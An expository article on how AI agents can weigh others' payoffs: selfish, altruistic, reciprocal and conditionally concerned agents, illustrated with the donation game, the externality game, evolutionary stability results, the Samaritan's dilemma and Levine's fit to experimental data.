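# Reciprocity and conditional concern among AI agents

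## What it means for an agent to value others' outcomes

An AI agent is a program that acts toward some goal, often on behalf of a person or a firm. When such agents trade, share a resource or divide up work, the result for each depends on what the others do, so a designer has to decide how much weight an agent should give to the others' results. An agent that gives them no weight can miss cooperation that would have left everyone better off, while one that always gives them the same weight will cooperate readily, even with agents that take its help and give nothing back. Reciprocity and conditional concern are ways to avoid both problems by making what an agent does for a partner, or how much it values the partner's results, depend on the partner. The subject has roots in game theory, economic experiments on altruism and spite, and machine learning, and researchers in these fields often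 use the same words for different things.

### Material payoff, utility and the concern weight

An agent's material payoff is what it receives in the interaction itself, such as money, computing time or points in a game. Its utility is whatever its choices maximise. For a selfish agent the two are the same. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, a survey of economists' work in this area, uses "selfish" in just this narrow sense, for preferences that do not directly depend on what other people consume. (In a looser sense anyone who maximises anything is selfish, and the word stops being useful.)

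The usual way to write down an agent that is not selfish is to add a share of the partner's payoff to its own:

$$U_i = \pi_i + w\,\pi_j$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the agent's material payoff, $\pi_j$ is its partner's, and $w$ is the concern weight. An agent with $w = 0$ is selfish, and one with $w = 1$ values a unit for its partner as much as a unit for itself. An agent with a negative weight is spiteful and is willing to give up some of its own payoff to lower its partner's. An agent with $w = 1/2$ will give up any amount under 50 cents to get its partner a dollar. A program has a concern weight of one half if it chooses as though the formula with $w = 1/2$ described its aims, so the definition doesn't require feelings.

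This form appears throughout the literature in different notation. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, builds on it to explain how people behave in laboratory bargaining games, with weights strictly between −1 and 1 so that nobody cares more about an opponent than about himself. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use it to study evolution. Selection in their model acts on material payoff while agents act on their utility, so an agent can achieve high utility and still die out. In machine learning, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) borrows social value orientation from psychology, with one weight for an agent's own reward and another for the rewards of others. Only the ratio of the two weights affects what the agent does,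 so they are equivalent to a single concern weight.

The formula assumes that both payoffs are in comparable units. It is also linear, so the agent trades its own gains against its partner's at the same rate however much either already has. Levine calls the linearity a convenient approximation and thought it unsuitable when the stakes are large. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* treats it as valid in the limit where altruism or spite is weak. The linear form is probably good enough for small repeated transactions between programs.

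### The donation game

A social dilemma is a situation where each agent gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate. The donation game is about the simplest example. As *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) describes it, each of two players chooses whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by $c$ and raises the other player's by $b$, with $b$ larger than $c$. For $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, the table gives the material payoffs and the agent's utility if its concern weight is one half or one.

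| What happens | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Agent's utility, w = 1/2 | Agent's utility, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Only the agent helps | −1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Only the partner helps | 3 | −1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A selfish agent considers only its own payoff. Helping leaves it 1 worse off whatever its partner does, so it doesn't help. Two selfish agents therefore get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by helping each other. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) distinguishes two incentives to defect in games like this. "Greed" is the gain from defecting on a partner who cooperates, and "fear" is the loss from cooperating with a partner who defects. In the donation game both equal $c$. Assuring a selfish agent that its partner will help therefore doesn't change its choice,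 because it still gains $c$ by defecting.

More realistic problems can have the same structure. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds under AI management, each with $10,000 to allocate. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. A fund that switches a dollar from its town to the climate loses 1 unit and gives the other fund 2, which is a donation game with $b = 2$ and $c = 1$. If the funds decide independently, both clean streets, though both would prefer spending all the money on the climate to this outcome.

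Now give an agent some concern. Helping changes its own payoff by $-c$ and its partner's by $+b$, so its utility changes by $-c + wb$. It helps whenever that is positive, which means whenever

$$w > \frac{c}{b} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* sets beside the same payoff matrix. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours a gene for altruism when $c/b$ is less than $r$, the degree of relationship between donor and recipient. The resemblance is only formal, because $w$ describes what the agent is trying to achieve rather than kinship.

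Two agents with weights above one third help each other and get 2 each. If one of them meets a selfish agent, it still helps, because the inequality includes nothing about the partner. It then gets −1 while the selfish agent gets 3. The loss is the same for any weight above the threshold, so an agent with a weight of 0.34 loses as much to a selfish partner as an agent with a weight of 1.

### Three kinds of agent

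A selfish agent never helps in a single donation game, whereas an unconditional cooperator helps even a partner that always defects. A reciprocator helps only those who help. The best-known reciprocator is tit-for-tat, a strategy for playing the same game repeatedly. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat did very well in computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

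Over ten rounds against a partner that never helps, an unconditional cooperator loses 10 and tit-for-tat loses 1. Against a partner that always helps, both earn 20. (Repeated play brings problems of its own, such as when to forgive a lapse.)

These labels describe conduct, and the same conduct can have different causes. An agent may cooperate unconditionally because its concern weight is fixed and high, or because it was instructed to. *You Only Align Once* (2026) includes a prompt for agents that gather and trade resources to survive. One of the prompt's principles is "Better to be taken advantage of than exploit others". The prompt directs the agent to accept bad deals to save another that is close to death, though it also puts the agent's own survival first. An agent may also have no concern for others and cooperate because it cannot defect. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*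 (2026) models people who hand their decisions to AI agents, one of which, the "moral AI", can only cooperate. That agent needs no preferences, and a selfish partner can take advantage of it as easily as if it cared.

### Cooperating from concern and cooperating because it pays

Sobel draws a similar distinction between two kinds of reciprocity. In instrumental reciprocity, a selfish agent returns kindness to keep a profitable relationship going or to earn a good reputation. In intrinsic reciprocity, the agent values another's gains more after kind treatment and less after unkind treatment, and will give something up to act on this preference.

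Sobel's running example is Paul, an executive who loses his job when business turns bad and then sabotages his old company's files for six months. If Paul is protecting his future prospects, he needs people to know that he did it, and he should sabotage less the older he is, since he has fewer working years left to benefit. If he is repaying an injury, his age should not matter, but it should matter a good deal whether his boss had any choice about firing him. The two explanations therefore make different predictions, although Sobel warns that one can usually make either explanation fit after the fact.

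A designer will see the difference when an agent no longer has an incentive to cooperate. An agent that cooperates only for its own benefit will stop in the last round, when nobody is watching, or when its partner is too weak to retaliate. An agent that places a fixed weight above one third on its partner's outcome will keep cooperating in all three cases, which makes it dependable but also easy to exploit.

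It is hard to tell whether a real system has regard for others or helps them for instrumental reasons. In one condition of the experiments in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol acted as if its utility were essentially the sum of its own credits and another agent's, which corresponds to a concern weight of about one. The same model became much less willing to give up resources for its counterpart in a "repeated evaluation" setting, so a concern weight inferred from one setting may not hold in another. The paper concludes overall that there is a mix of regard for others and instrumental motives.

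### Names for concern that depends on the partner

"Conditional concern" here means a concern weight that rises or falls with the partner's character, conduct or commitments, though the term has no fixed technical definition. Suppose an agent's weight is one half toward partners that help and zero toward partners that do not. In the donation game, the agent helps when its weight is above one third, so it behaves as a reciprocator. If the two weights were 0.9 and 0.5 instead, its concern would still be conditional, but it would help everyone because both weights are above one third.

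Moving from unconditional to conditional concern replaces one weight per agent with one weight per pair of agents. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) assumes unconditional concern, meaning that an agent's level of altruism does not depend on whom it interacts with. "Conditional altruism" can refer to either of two kinds of preferences. Levine lets the weight depend on how altruistic the agent believes its partner to be, which theorists call type-dependent preferences. Economists call preferences reciprocal when the weight responds to how the partner behaves, as in Sobel's intrinsic reciprocity.

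The term "conditional cooperator" is more loosely related to concern for others. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* uses it for a person who gets extra utility from mutual cooperation, and who therefore cooperates only when she thinks the other side is likely enough to do so. Her extra utility depends on both sides cooperating, so she need not care what the other person earns.

Even the word "reciprocity" has no settled meaning. Sobel notes that economists use "negative reciprocity" for punishing people who treat you badly, while the anthropologists Marshall Sahlins and Elman Service used it for ordinary transactions in which each side seeks its own advantage.

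### Exploitation, and why an altruist should mind it

A partner exploits an agent when the partner gains from the agent's cooperation or concern and the agent ends up worse off than if it had withheld them. "Worse off" refers to material payoff, and in the donation game the baseline is the 0 that each side gets when neither helps. An agent that helps and receives help in return gets 2, so its partner has not exploited it, even though the agent could have gotten 3 by cheating. If the agent helps a selfish partner, it gets −1, and the partner has exploited it.

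One objection is that an altruist does not mind the loss. An agent with a concern weight of 1 gets a utility of 2 from losing 1 so that its partner can gain 3, and 0 from refusing. The agent has done well by its own standard, so it seems odd to call it a victim.

The objection is right about a single gift between two parties who will not interact again, if no one else is affected. AI agents will rarely be in that position.

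The agent usually gives away something that belongs to somebody else. If it acts for a principal (the person or firm it represents), the principal bears the loss of 1, and the principal's concern weight toward the partner may well be zero. Even a generous principal probably has particular recipients in mind. Over a thousand such encounters, the principal loses a thousand units, even though each one raises the agent's utility.

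What the taker does with its gains also matters. Suppose each unit it receives lets it do $h$ units of harm to bystanders. An agent that gives bystanders the same full weight as its partner then values the gift at $-1 + 3 - 3h$, which is negative once $h$ exceeds two thirds. The harm counts against the gift by the altruist's own values, but an agent whose formula leaves out bystanders will overlook it.

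*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* calculates average payoffs in a population of $N$ players where any two may meet. Cooperators earn $c + b/(N-1)$ less than defectors, however many cooperators there are. The second term arises because no player meets itself, so a defector has one more cooperator to meet than a cooperator has. In a population of 100 with the numbers used here, the gap is about 1.03 per encounter. If developers copy the agents that earn most, or users switch to them, the altruists disappear, along with the help they gave.

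It makes sense to measure generosity and vulnerability separately. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* has separate entries for how likely an agent is to benefit others when doing so leaves it materially worse off, and for how easily others can exploit it. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) says that any agent that has to deal with strangers should both cooperate reciprocally with like-minded partners and resist attempts to exploit it.

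Finally, unconditional help rewards defection. A selfish partner that learns from experience finds that it gets 3 by defecting on an unconditional cooperator and only 2 by cooperating, so it defects, and it may then defect on the next agent it meets too. If help depended on help in return, the partner would get 0 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. A full altruist, with a concern weight of 1, gets a utility of 4 when both sides help and only 2 when it helps alone, so it has reason to withhold help if doing so would lead the partner to cooperate.

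## How unconditional concern is exploited, and when it survives

In the donation game an agent either helps or doesn't, and a selfish partner never helps, whatever the agent does. In much shared work, agents instead choose how much to contribute, such as how much computing time to put into a dataset they both use. The partner can then adjust its effort to the agent's, and whether unconditional concern survives depends a good deal on how the partner adjusts.

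A selfish partner learns that an agent values the partner's payoff, perhaps from the agent's published instructions or from watching it work. The partner predicts how much effort the agent will put in and chooses its own effort to benefit itself most. If this earns the partner more than other agents earn, developers copy it and selfish agents spread. Exploitation doesn't always make selfish agents spread, though, and it takes some arithmetic to see when it does.

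### The externality game

The economists Helmut Bester and Werner Güth published the standard example in 1998, and DiGiovanni and colleagues call it the externality game. Two agents each choose a level of effort $a$, and agent $i$ receives the material payoff

$$\pi_i = a_i(\kappa a_j + m - a_i).$$

The number $m$ sets the return on an agent's effort when its partner does nothing, and the final $-a_i$ term makes each further unit of effort less worthwhile. The number $\kappa$ measures how much the partner's effort adds to the return on the agent's own. When $\kappa$ is positive, each agent's work benefits the other, and each has more reason to work hard if the other does. The figures below use $\kappa = 0.5$ and $m = 1$.

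An agent with concern weight $w_i$ maximises $\pi_i + w_i\pi_j$. Setting the derivative with respect to its own effort to zero gives its best reply to a partner's effort $a_j$:

$$a_i = \frac{m + \kappa(1 + w_i)a_j}{2}$$

If both agents play best replies to each other, they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can raise its own utility by changing only its own effort. Each pair of agents here has exactly one equilibrium, and the table gives its efforts and material payoffs.

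| First agent and second agent | First agent's effort | Second agent's effort | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Full altruist and full altruist (w = 1) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Full altruist and selfish | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.429 | 0.510 |
| Weight 1/3 and weight 1/3 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
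| Weight 1/3 and selfish | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.446 | 0.465 |

Two full altruists each get the highest payoff possible for two agents who choose the same effort. When a full altruist meets a selfish agent, the altruist works harder because it counts the benefit to its partner as its own. If both were selfish, each would get 0.444. Instead, the altruist gets 0.429 and the selfish agent gets 0.510. By the earlier definition, the selfish agent has exploited the altruist.

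Now suppose a large population consists of full altruists, who meet at random and earn 0.500 each. A single selfish newcomer meets only altruists and earns 0.510, so developers copy it. Selfish agents still earn more than altruists as they spread, because against a selfish partner a selfish agent earns 0.444 and an altruist only 0.429. The process stops when everyone is selfish and earns 0.444, which is less than everyone earned at the start.

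### Why a weight of one third survives

The result is different if the population begins with a weight of one third. A selfish newcomer still earns more than its partner in each meeting, 0.465 to 0.446. But the newcomer is rare, so the other agents almost always meet each other and earn 0.469, which is more than the newcomer earns, and selfishness doesn't spread. In a population of selfish agents, a newcomer with a weight of one third earns 0.446 while the others earn 0.444, so moderate concern can spread from a small start.

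With a selfish partner, the moderate agent gets 0.446, slightly more than the 0.444 it would get by being selfish itself. The selfish partner gains more from this concern than the moderate agent does, but because both gain, the moderate agent hasn't been exploited in the sense used here.

Moderate concern benefits an agent because it works as a commitment. A selfish agent that knows its partner has a concern weight of one third expects that partner to work hard. This makes the selfish agent's own effort worth more, so it raises that effort from 0.667 to 0.682. The moderate agent thus gets extra effort from its partner in exchange for some of its own.

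One can work out how much concern is worth having. If an agent works one unit harder, a partner with weight $w$ raises its own effort by $\kappa(1+w)/2$, which is the slope of the best-reply formula. Each unit of the partner's effort is worth $\kappa a_i$ to the agent. The agent's concern has already pushed its effort past the point that is best for its own payoff taken alone, and there the last unit of effort costs it $w\kappa a_j$. When two identical agents meet, $a_i = a_j$, so cost and benefit balance when

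$$w = \frac{\kappa(1+w)}{2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w^* = \frac{\kappa}{2-\kappa}.$$

For $\kappa = 0.5$, the surviving weight is one third. It equals the effort the partner returns for each extra unit it sees. A population of full altruists is too generous by this standard, because each returns only half a unit per extra unit. The surviving weight approaches 1 as $\kappa$ approaches 1.

A population with this weight is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group of newcomers with any other weight earns less than the residents do. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, a survey of this literature, point out that altruism does not succeed here because altruists benefit from meeting each other. A rare altruist among selfish agents practically never meets another altruist. It succeeds because it changes how selfish partners behave. (Alger and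 Weibull print the surviving weight as $\kappa/2$, but the figures they give for Bester and Güth's model imply $\kappa/(2-\kappa)$.)

The margins in the table are small enough that population size matters. A lone selfish agent loses out only if the residents it takes advantage of are a small part of the population. In a population of six or fewer, where every pair meets equally often, it would earn more than the average resident with a weight of one third, because it lowers their average. Concern is therefore less likely to survive in a market with a handful of competing agents than the large-population model suggests.

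### What the result depends on

Unconditional concern survives only if the partner responds to more effort with more effort of its own. When $\kappa$ is negative, each agent's activity harms the other, as when two agents compete for time on the same server. Bester and Güth allowed only weights between zero and one and concluded that selfishness was stable in this case. In 2000 Alex Possajennikov removed the restriction and found that the formula for $w^*$ still holds, which makes the surviving weight negative (−0.2 for $\kappa = -0.5$). Spite then survives by the same mechanism that protects altruism when $\kappa$ is positive. A spiteful agent with this weight uses the server more heavily, its selfish partner backs off, and the spiteful agent earns 0.1607, whereas two selfish agents would earn 0.1600 each. Once spite has taken over, every agent earns 0.1563, which is less than if all were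 selfish.

In the donation game, a selfish partner doesn't respond to the agent's concern, even if it can see it. An agent with an unconditional weight above $c/b$ therefore helps such a partner and gets nothing in return, so it always loses to selfishness. A weight below $c/b$ survives only because it never leads the agent to help.

For concern to survive, partners must also be able to see it. Suppose agents cannot observe each other's weights and almost all of them, the residents, have a weight of one third. The residents put in 0.750 because they expect to meet agents like themselves. A selfish newcomer puts in 0.688 and earns 0.473, more than the residents' 0.469. If weights were visible, the residents would cut their effort to 0.727 when they met the newcomer, and this small cut would be enough to keep selfish agents out.

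Alger and Weibull report that in a very large population where pairs form at random and preferences are private, selfishness is stable against every preference that would lead an agent to act differently, and all those other preferences are unstable. But they also find that if agents with the same rare preference meet each other more often than they would by chance, for instance because they stay near where they originated, evolution favours agents that mix self-interest with a "Kantian" concern, giving some weight to what would happen if others acted as they do.

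AI agents may not satisfy the visibility condition. A developer can publish an agent's instructions, but a selfish agent has a reason to pretend that its weight is one third, because it also earns 0.473 if others believe it. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume in their model that agents know each other's utility functions. In defense, they cite work showing that players' beliefs about each other become accurate in repeated interactions under certain conditions, but they acknowledge that players often have an incentive to send false signals.

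### Partners that refuse to adjust

Even with visible preferences, the argument for moderate concern assumes that a partner always gives its best reply, and an agent that does this is open to pressure. Alger and Weibull illustrate this with the hawk-dove game, in which two players contest a prize. If both play "hawk", each loses 1, and if both play "dove", each gets 2. If one plays hawk and the other dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 0. A selfish agent facing a partner it knows will always play hawk will play dove, because 0 is better than −1. Agents committed to hawk can therefore enter a selfish population, and in this example the two kinds earn the same amount when hawks make up 10/13 of the population.

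A natural defence is to ignore what a partner is known to want. DiGiovanni and colleagues add this option to the model as "behavioral" strategies, which play the same action against every partner. "Rational" strategies have a concern weight and play the best reply to whatever partner they meet. Rational agents can see which type a partner is, along with its fixed action or its concern weight.

The paper's first proposition covers a class of symmetric two-player games that includes the externality game. A strategy is neutrally stable if newcomers can do as well as the residents but no better. In this larger set of strategies, the fixed strategy that plays the selfish equilibrium is neutrally stable, and so is any rational strategy that was neutrally stable against other rational strategies. No strategy is evolutionarily stable, so none reliably drives out newcomers that do equally well.

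The numbers in the table show how this undermines altruism. In a population with a weight of one third, an agent that always puts in 0.750 earns 0.469 against the residents, and they earn the same against it, so its share of the population can drift upward by chance. It behaves just like the altruists when no selfish agents are present, but it does not cut its effort when it meets one. Once these fixed agents make up about half of the population, a purely selfish newcomer earns more than 0.469 on average and can begin to spread.

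The second proposition subtracts a small penalty from the payoff of rational strategies, because working out a best reply to each partner takes more computation than always taking the same action. However small the penalty is, the only evolutionarily stable strategy is to always play the action of the selfish equilibrium. A newcomer to a population of rational agents can always play the action they play against each other and get the same payoff without the penalty, so no rational population is stable. Among fixed actions, only that of the selfish equilibrium is a best reply to itself.

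DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that concern does badly in these results because they consider only one game at a time. An agent that relies on fixed actions needs a separate one for each kind of situation, whereas an agent with a concern weight can use the same weight in all of them. To account for this, DiGiovanni and colleagues penalize each strategy for every distinct number it has to store. A strategy with two fixed actions incurs this penalty twice, while a rational strategy incurs it once, plus a separate penalty for thinking.

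They test the idea in simulations with ten agents, thirty rounds and two externality games that differ only in $\kappa$. In each round an agent usually switches to the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population. The probability that it switches to a random strategy instead starts at 1%, shrinks each round and is zero from round 22 on. The penalty for thinking is 0.00001, and the penalty per stored number is 0.001 or 0.002 in most runs.

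With charges at that level, rational agents took over in most settings. When one game had almost no externality and the other a strong one, the population became altruistic or spiteful depending on the sign of the strong one. If the stronger $\kappa$ was 0.1 or less in size, the weights stayed near zero. In an even mix of games with $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\kappa = -0.5$, the population became somewhat altruistic. But when the harmful game was strong ($\kappa = -0.75$) and the beneficial one weak ($\kappa = 0.05$), the harmful game only had to make up about a tenth of play for the population to become spiteful, and the same pattern held for altruism with the signs reversed. When nine games in ten had $\kappa = -0.5$ and the rest $\kappa = 0.5$, the rational population's total payoff was close to the lowest in the experiment.

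These runs do not show that complexity costs would favour concern in practice. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the complexity cost at roughly the smallest value that made rational strategies win almost every time, which is at least a hundred times the cost of thinking. They concede that this might seem unrealistically large, but argue that an agent develops a general decision procedure once, while it has to keep learning new rules of thumb and recognising when each applies. That seems plausible for agents that face many unfamiliar situations, though this work does not measure the cost of either in real systems. They also suggest that reinforcement learning could produce concern or spite in the same way, since training often penalises complicated policies and neural networks may be biased toward simple functions.

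Another objection to the stability of moderate concern is called the "secret handshake". Two agents with a weight of one third earn 0.469 each, though they could have earned 0.500. A newcomer could behave as the residents do when it meets them and put in full effort when it meets its own kind. It would then do as well as the residents when it meets them and better than they do when it meets its own kind. As Alger and Weibull recount, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that if any utility function can arise and all are visible, only efficient behaviour can be stable in games with finitely many actions. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that a strategy that distinguishes its own kind from others is more complex than the ones it would replace. If that complexity lowers its payoff, it can't invade a population that plays the fixed selfish action. They only conjecture that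 something similar holds across several games, where altruism was supposed to recover, so the objection still has some force there.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) compares selfish agents with "efficient" ones, which maximise the sum of both payoffs and so have a concern weight of one. Even when agents can choose their partners, neither kind is sure to prevail in every game. Selfish agents can get stuck in an equilibrium that wastes payoff for both sides, and so can agents with a weight between zero and one.

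### Help that invites need

In all of these games, the two sides act at the same time. A partner that acts first can create a need that the agent will then want to meet, which is worse than holding back effort.

Suppose a partner can use 1 unit of resources to back up its data. If it doesn't, it will lose data worth 4 units to it, unless the agent uses 2 units to rebuild the data. The last column gives the utility of an agent with a concern weight of one.

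| What happens | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Full altruist's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner makes the backup | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| No backup, agent rebuilds the data | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| No backup, agent refuses | 0 | −4 | −4 |

A selfish agent would refuse to rebuild the data, so its partner makes the backup. Once the data are gone, an agent with a weight above one half prefers to rebuild them. A selfish partner that knows this skips the backup, which avoids a loss of 1 for itself but makes the agent lose 2. The altruist is then worse off by its own standard, with a utility of −2 instead of −1, so one can't reply that it doesn't mind being used, as one could in a single donation game.

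The agent could announce beforehand that it will not rebuild the data, but the partner has little reason to believe it. Refusing would lower a full altruist's utility by 2 units, but would lower the utility of an agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of 0.6 by only 0.4. The more an agent values its partner's payoff, the less credible its threat is.

The economist James Buchanan named this problem the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2025), a reprint of the essay, treats a range of social problems as symptoms of one underlying problem, which it traces to compassion. According to a summary by Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein, relayed by Econlib, people who get bailed out when their risky decisions go wrong are likely to take fewer precautions. Helping them also signals to others that precautions are unnecessary, while refusing leaves some people badly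 off. ProMarket stresses that Buchanan was also concerned with "strategic courage", which in the example would mean letting the data be lost so that the partner makes a backup next time.

An agent can also avoid the dilemma by committing itself before the partner decides. For example, its developer might remove its permission to rebuild other agents' data. Dijkstra (2006), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, finds that an altruist who moves first can get her best outcome from a group of selfish agents only when each selfish agent's action has no marginal effect on anyone else's payoff. The backup meets this condition, so moving first works.

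Unconditional concern can survive when the altruist moves last, provided a selfish agent cannot manipulate the price of its own payoff, meaning what the altruist must pay to raise it. The partner in the example manipulates this price by skipping the backup, which creates a situation where 2 units of the agent's money buy the partner 4 units of benefit. When the price is fixed, moving last can work well. For example, a selfish child may work to raise the whole family's income if a parent will share it out afterwards, a result known as the rotten kid theorem.

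### When concern leaves both sides worse off

Commitment can leave both sides worse off than if the agent were selfish. Suppose the permission that lets the agent rebuild the data also supports a joint project worth 0.25 to each side. If the agent gives up the permission, the partner makes the backup, and the payoffs are −0.25 for the agent and −1.25 for the partner. A full altruist prefers this outcome (utility −1.5) to rebuilding the data (utility −2). If the agent were selfish, the partner would make the backup anyway, the project would continue, and the payoffs would be 0 for the agent and −1 for the partner.

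Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, criticise the view that altruism improves how families allocate their resources. They argue that altruism often makes a person exploitable, and that family members then behave in ways that hurt everyone. The altruist's own precautions can cause the harm, because she may take undesirable actions to discourage later exploitation. The selfish party may therefore lose as well as the altruist.

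Bernheim and Stark add that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements, since they may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal. Suppose two agents in the donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$ have agreed to help each other, and one of them stops. A selfish agent that withholds its help in return saves 1 every round, so its partner will readily believe a threat to do so. A full altruist loses 2 units of utility for every round in which it withholds help. Withholding may still be worthwhile if the partner soon resumes helping, but a partner that expects the altruist to relent first can wait until it does.

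These arguments don't imply that more concern is generally bad. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* shows that when everyone in a group is equally altruistic toward everyone else, more altruism can lower the group's total payoff only if the equilibrium strategies are unstable. With stable strategies, the total rises or stays the same. In the externality game, for example, each agent's payoff rises from 0.444 to 0.469 to 0.500 as the shared weight goes from zero to one third to one. The problem in the backup example arises because only one side is concerned about the other. A partner with a weight above one half would count the agent's payoff loss of 2 as more than 1 and would make the backup without any threat.

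## Concern that depends on what the partner is like

In the backup example, the partner could exploit the agent because the agent valued the partner's payoff no matter what the partner was like. An agent could instead care most about partners that also care about others. Economists have proposed several utility functions that work this way, mostly to explain how people behave in experiments, and a designer could build any of them into a program.

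### Levine's formula

Levine gives each player an altruism coefficient $a$, a fixed trait between −1 and 1. The concern weight that agent $i$ places on the payoff of agent $j$ depends on both coefficients:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{a_i + \lambda a_j}{1+\lambda}$$

The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the partner's coefficient matters. If $\lambda$ is zero, concern is unconditional and the weight is $a_i$. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ makes the weight equal $a_i$ when the partner has the same coefficient as the agent.

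In the donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, an agent helps if the weight it gives its partner's payoff is above one third. An agent with $a_i = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a partner with the same coefficient a weight of $(0.4 + 0.2)/1.5 = 0.40$, so it helps. It gives a selfish partner, whose coefficient is zero, a weight of $0.4/1.5 = 0.27$, so it doesn't help. It helps any partner whose coefficient is above 0.2.

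The formula can't stop a very generous agent from helping selfish partners. An agent with a coefficient of 0.6 and the same $\lambda$ has a weight of 0.40 toward a selfish partner and helps it. Since $\lambda$ can't exceed 1, the weight on a selfish partner is never less than half of $a_i$, so an agent with a coefficient above two thirds helps selfish partners in this game whatever its $\lambda$. The problem is worse when the helper gives up little relative to what the partner gains. If the helper gives up 1 and the partner gains 10, only agents with coefficients between 0.1 and 0.2 can both help partners like themselves and refuse selfish ones.

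### How well it fits what people do

Levine added the partner's coefficient because unconditional concern didn't fit the results of the ultimatum game. In this game, one player demands part of $10, and if the second player rejects the demand, both get nothing. A selfish second player would accept almost any demand. Alvin Roth and colleagues ran the game in four countries, and Levine grouped the demands from the last of ten rounds as follows.

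| Demand | Share of first players who made it | Share of these demands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| About $5 | 28% | 100% |
| About $6 | 52% | 82% |
| About $7 | 20% | 65% |

Levine assumes that the altruistic 28% of the population demand $5, a "normal" 52% demand $6 and a spiteful 20% demand $7. For 65% of $7 demands to be accepted, all the altruists and some of the normal players have to accept them, so normal players must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting. Accepting gives a normal player $3 and the opponent $7. If concern is unconditional, indifference means $3 + 7w = 0$, so the weight w on the opponent's payoff is −3/7, or about −0.43. But a player that spiteful would do better by demanding $7 (expected utility 3.71) than $6 (3.43), and normal players demand $6. Unconditional spite therefore can't explain both the rejections and the $6 demands.

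Conditional concern removes the conflict, because a player who demands $7 reveals that they are spiteful. Levine settles on $\lambda = 0.45$, with coefficients of −0.22 for normal players and −0.9 for spiteful ones. A normal player then has a weight of −0.22 on another normal player and −0.43 on a spiteful one.

Levine chose these numbers to fit the data, so the fit doesn't test his theory. To test it, he used results from a version of the centipede game that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had run. Two players take turns to either take most of a pot of money, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles the pot. At the last move, the second player can take $3.20 and leave $0.80, or pass and get $1.60 while the first player gets $6.40. Of those who reached this move, 18% passed. Levine used this figure to set the altruists' coefficient at 0.29, so he had nothing left to adjust when he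 predicted the earlier moves. He measured each theory's error as the average amount players gave up by not doing what the theory says is best for them. This was about 1.5 cents per game for his theory and 14.5 cents for the theory that everyone is selfish.

Levine also applied the same numbers to an experiment by Mark Isaac and James Walker, in which players could keep tokens or contribute them to a common pool. Each contributed token paid every member of the group, including the contributor, a fraction of its value. The table shows the minimum coefficient at which contributing is worthwhile for a player, the share of players above it, and the share of tokens contributed in the final round.

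| Return to each member per token | Group size | Coefficient needed | Predicted contribution | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 1.22 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 10 | 0.47 | 0% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.26 | 28% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.15 | 28% | 24% |

(The coefficients here come from Levine's formula. His printed coefficients are slightly lower, apparently because they omit one term, but the predictions are the same.) The theory matches the totals well but individual contributions less well. It implies that each player contributes everything or nothing, but most contributors gave only some of their tokens. The players also played repeatedly with the same people, so some may have contributed to encourage others to do the same.

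The theory predicts that concern makes no difference when many buyers compete for one object. Roth and colleagues also had nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each of them, and the price rose to $9.95 or $10 within seven rounds, as it would with selfish buyers. A buyer who bids low, whether out of spite or greed, lets another buyer make the trade. AI agents in a crowded market may likewise look selfish whatever their utility functions are.

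The weakest part of Levine's account is how much spite it assumes. His numbers imply that a fifth of people would pay about 69 cents to take a dollar away from an average stranger. Rotemberg, in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, argues that people instead become angry at others who show that they are not even minimally altruistic, and that this explains the results with more plausible numbers.

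### Turning concern into spite

Under Levine's formula, an altruist never puts a negative weight on a selfish partner. Sethi and Somanathan (1999), in *Preference Evolution and Reciprocity*, study preferences that do. Noeske (2011), in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs*, gives their weight as

$$w_{ij} = \frac{a_i + \lambda(a_j - a_i)}{1+\lambda}$$

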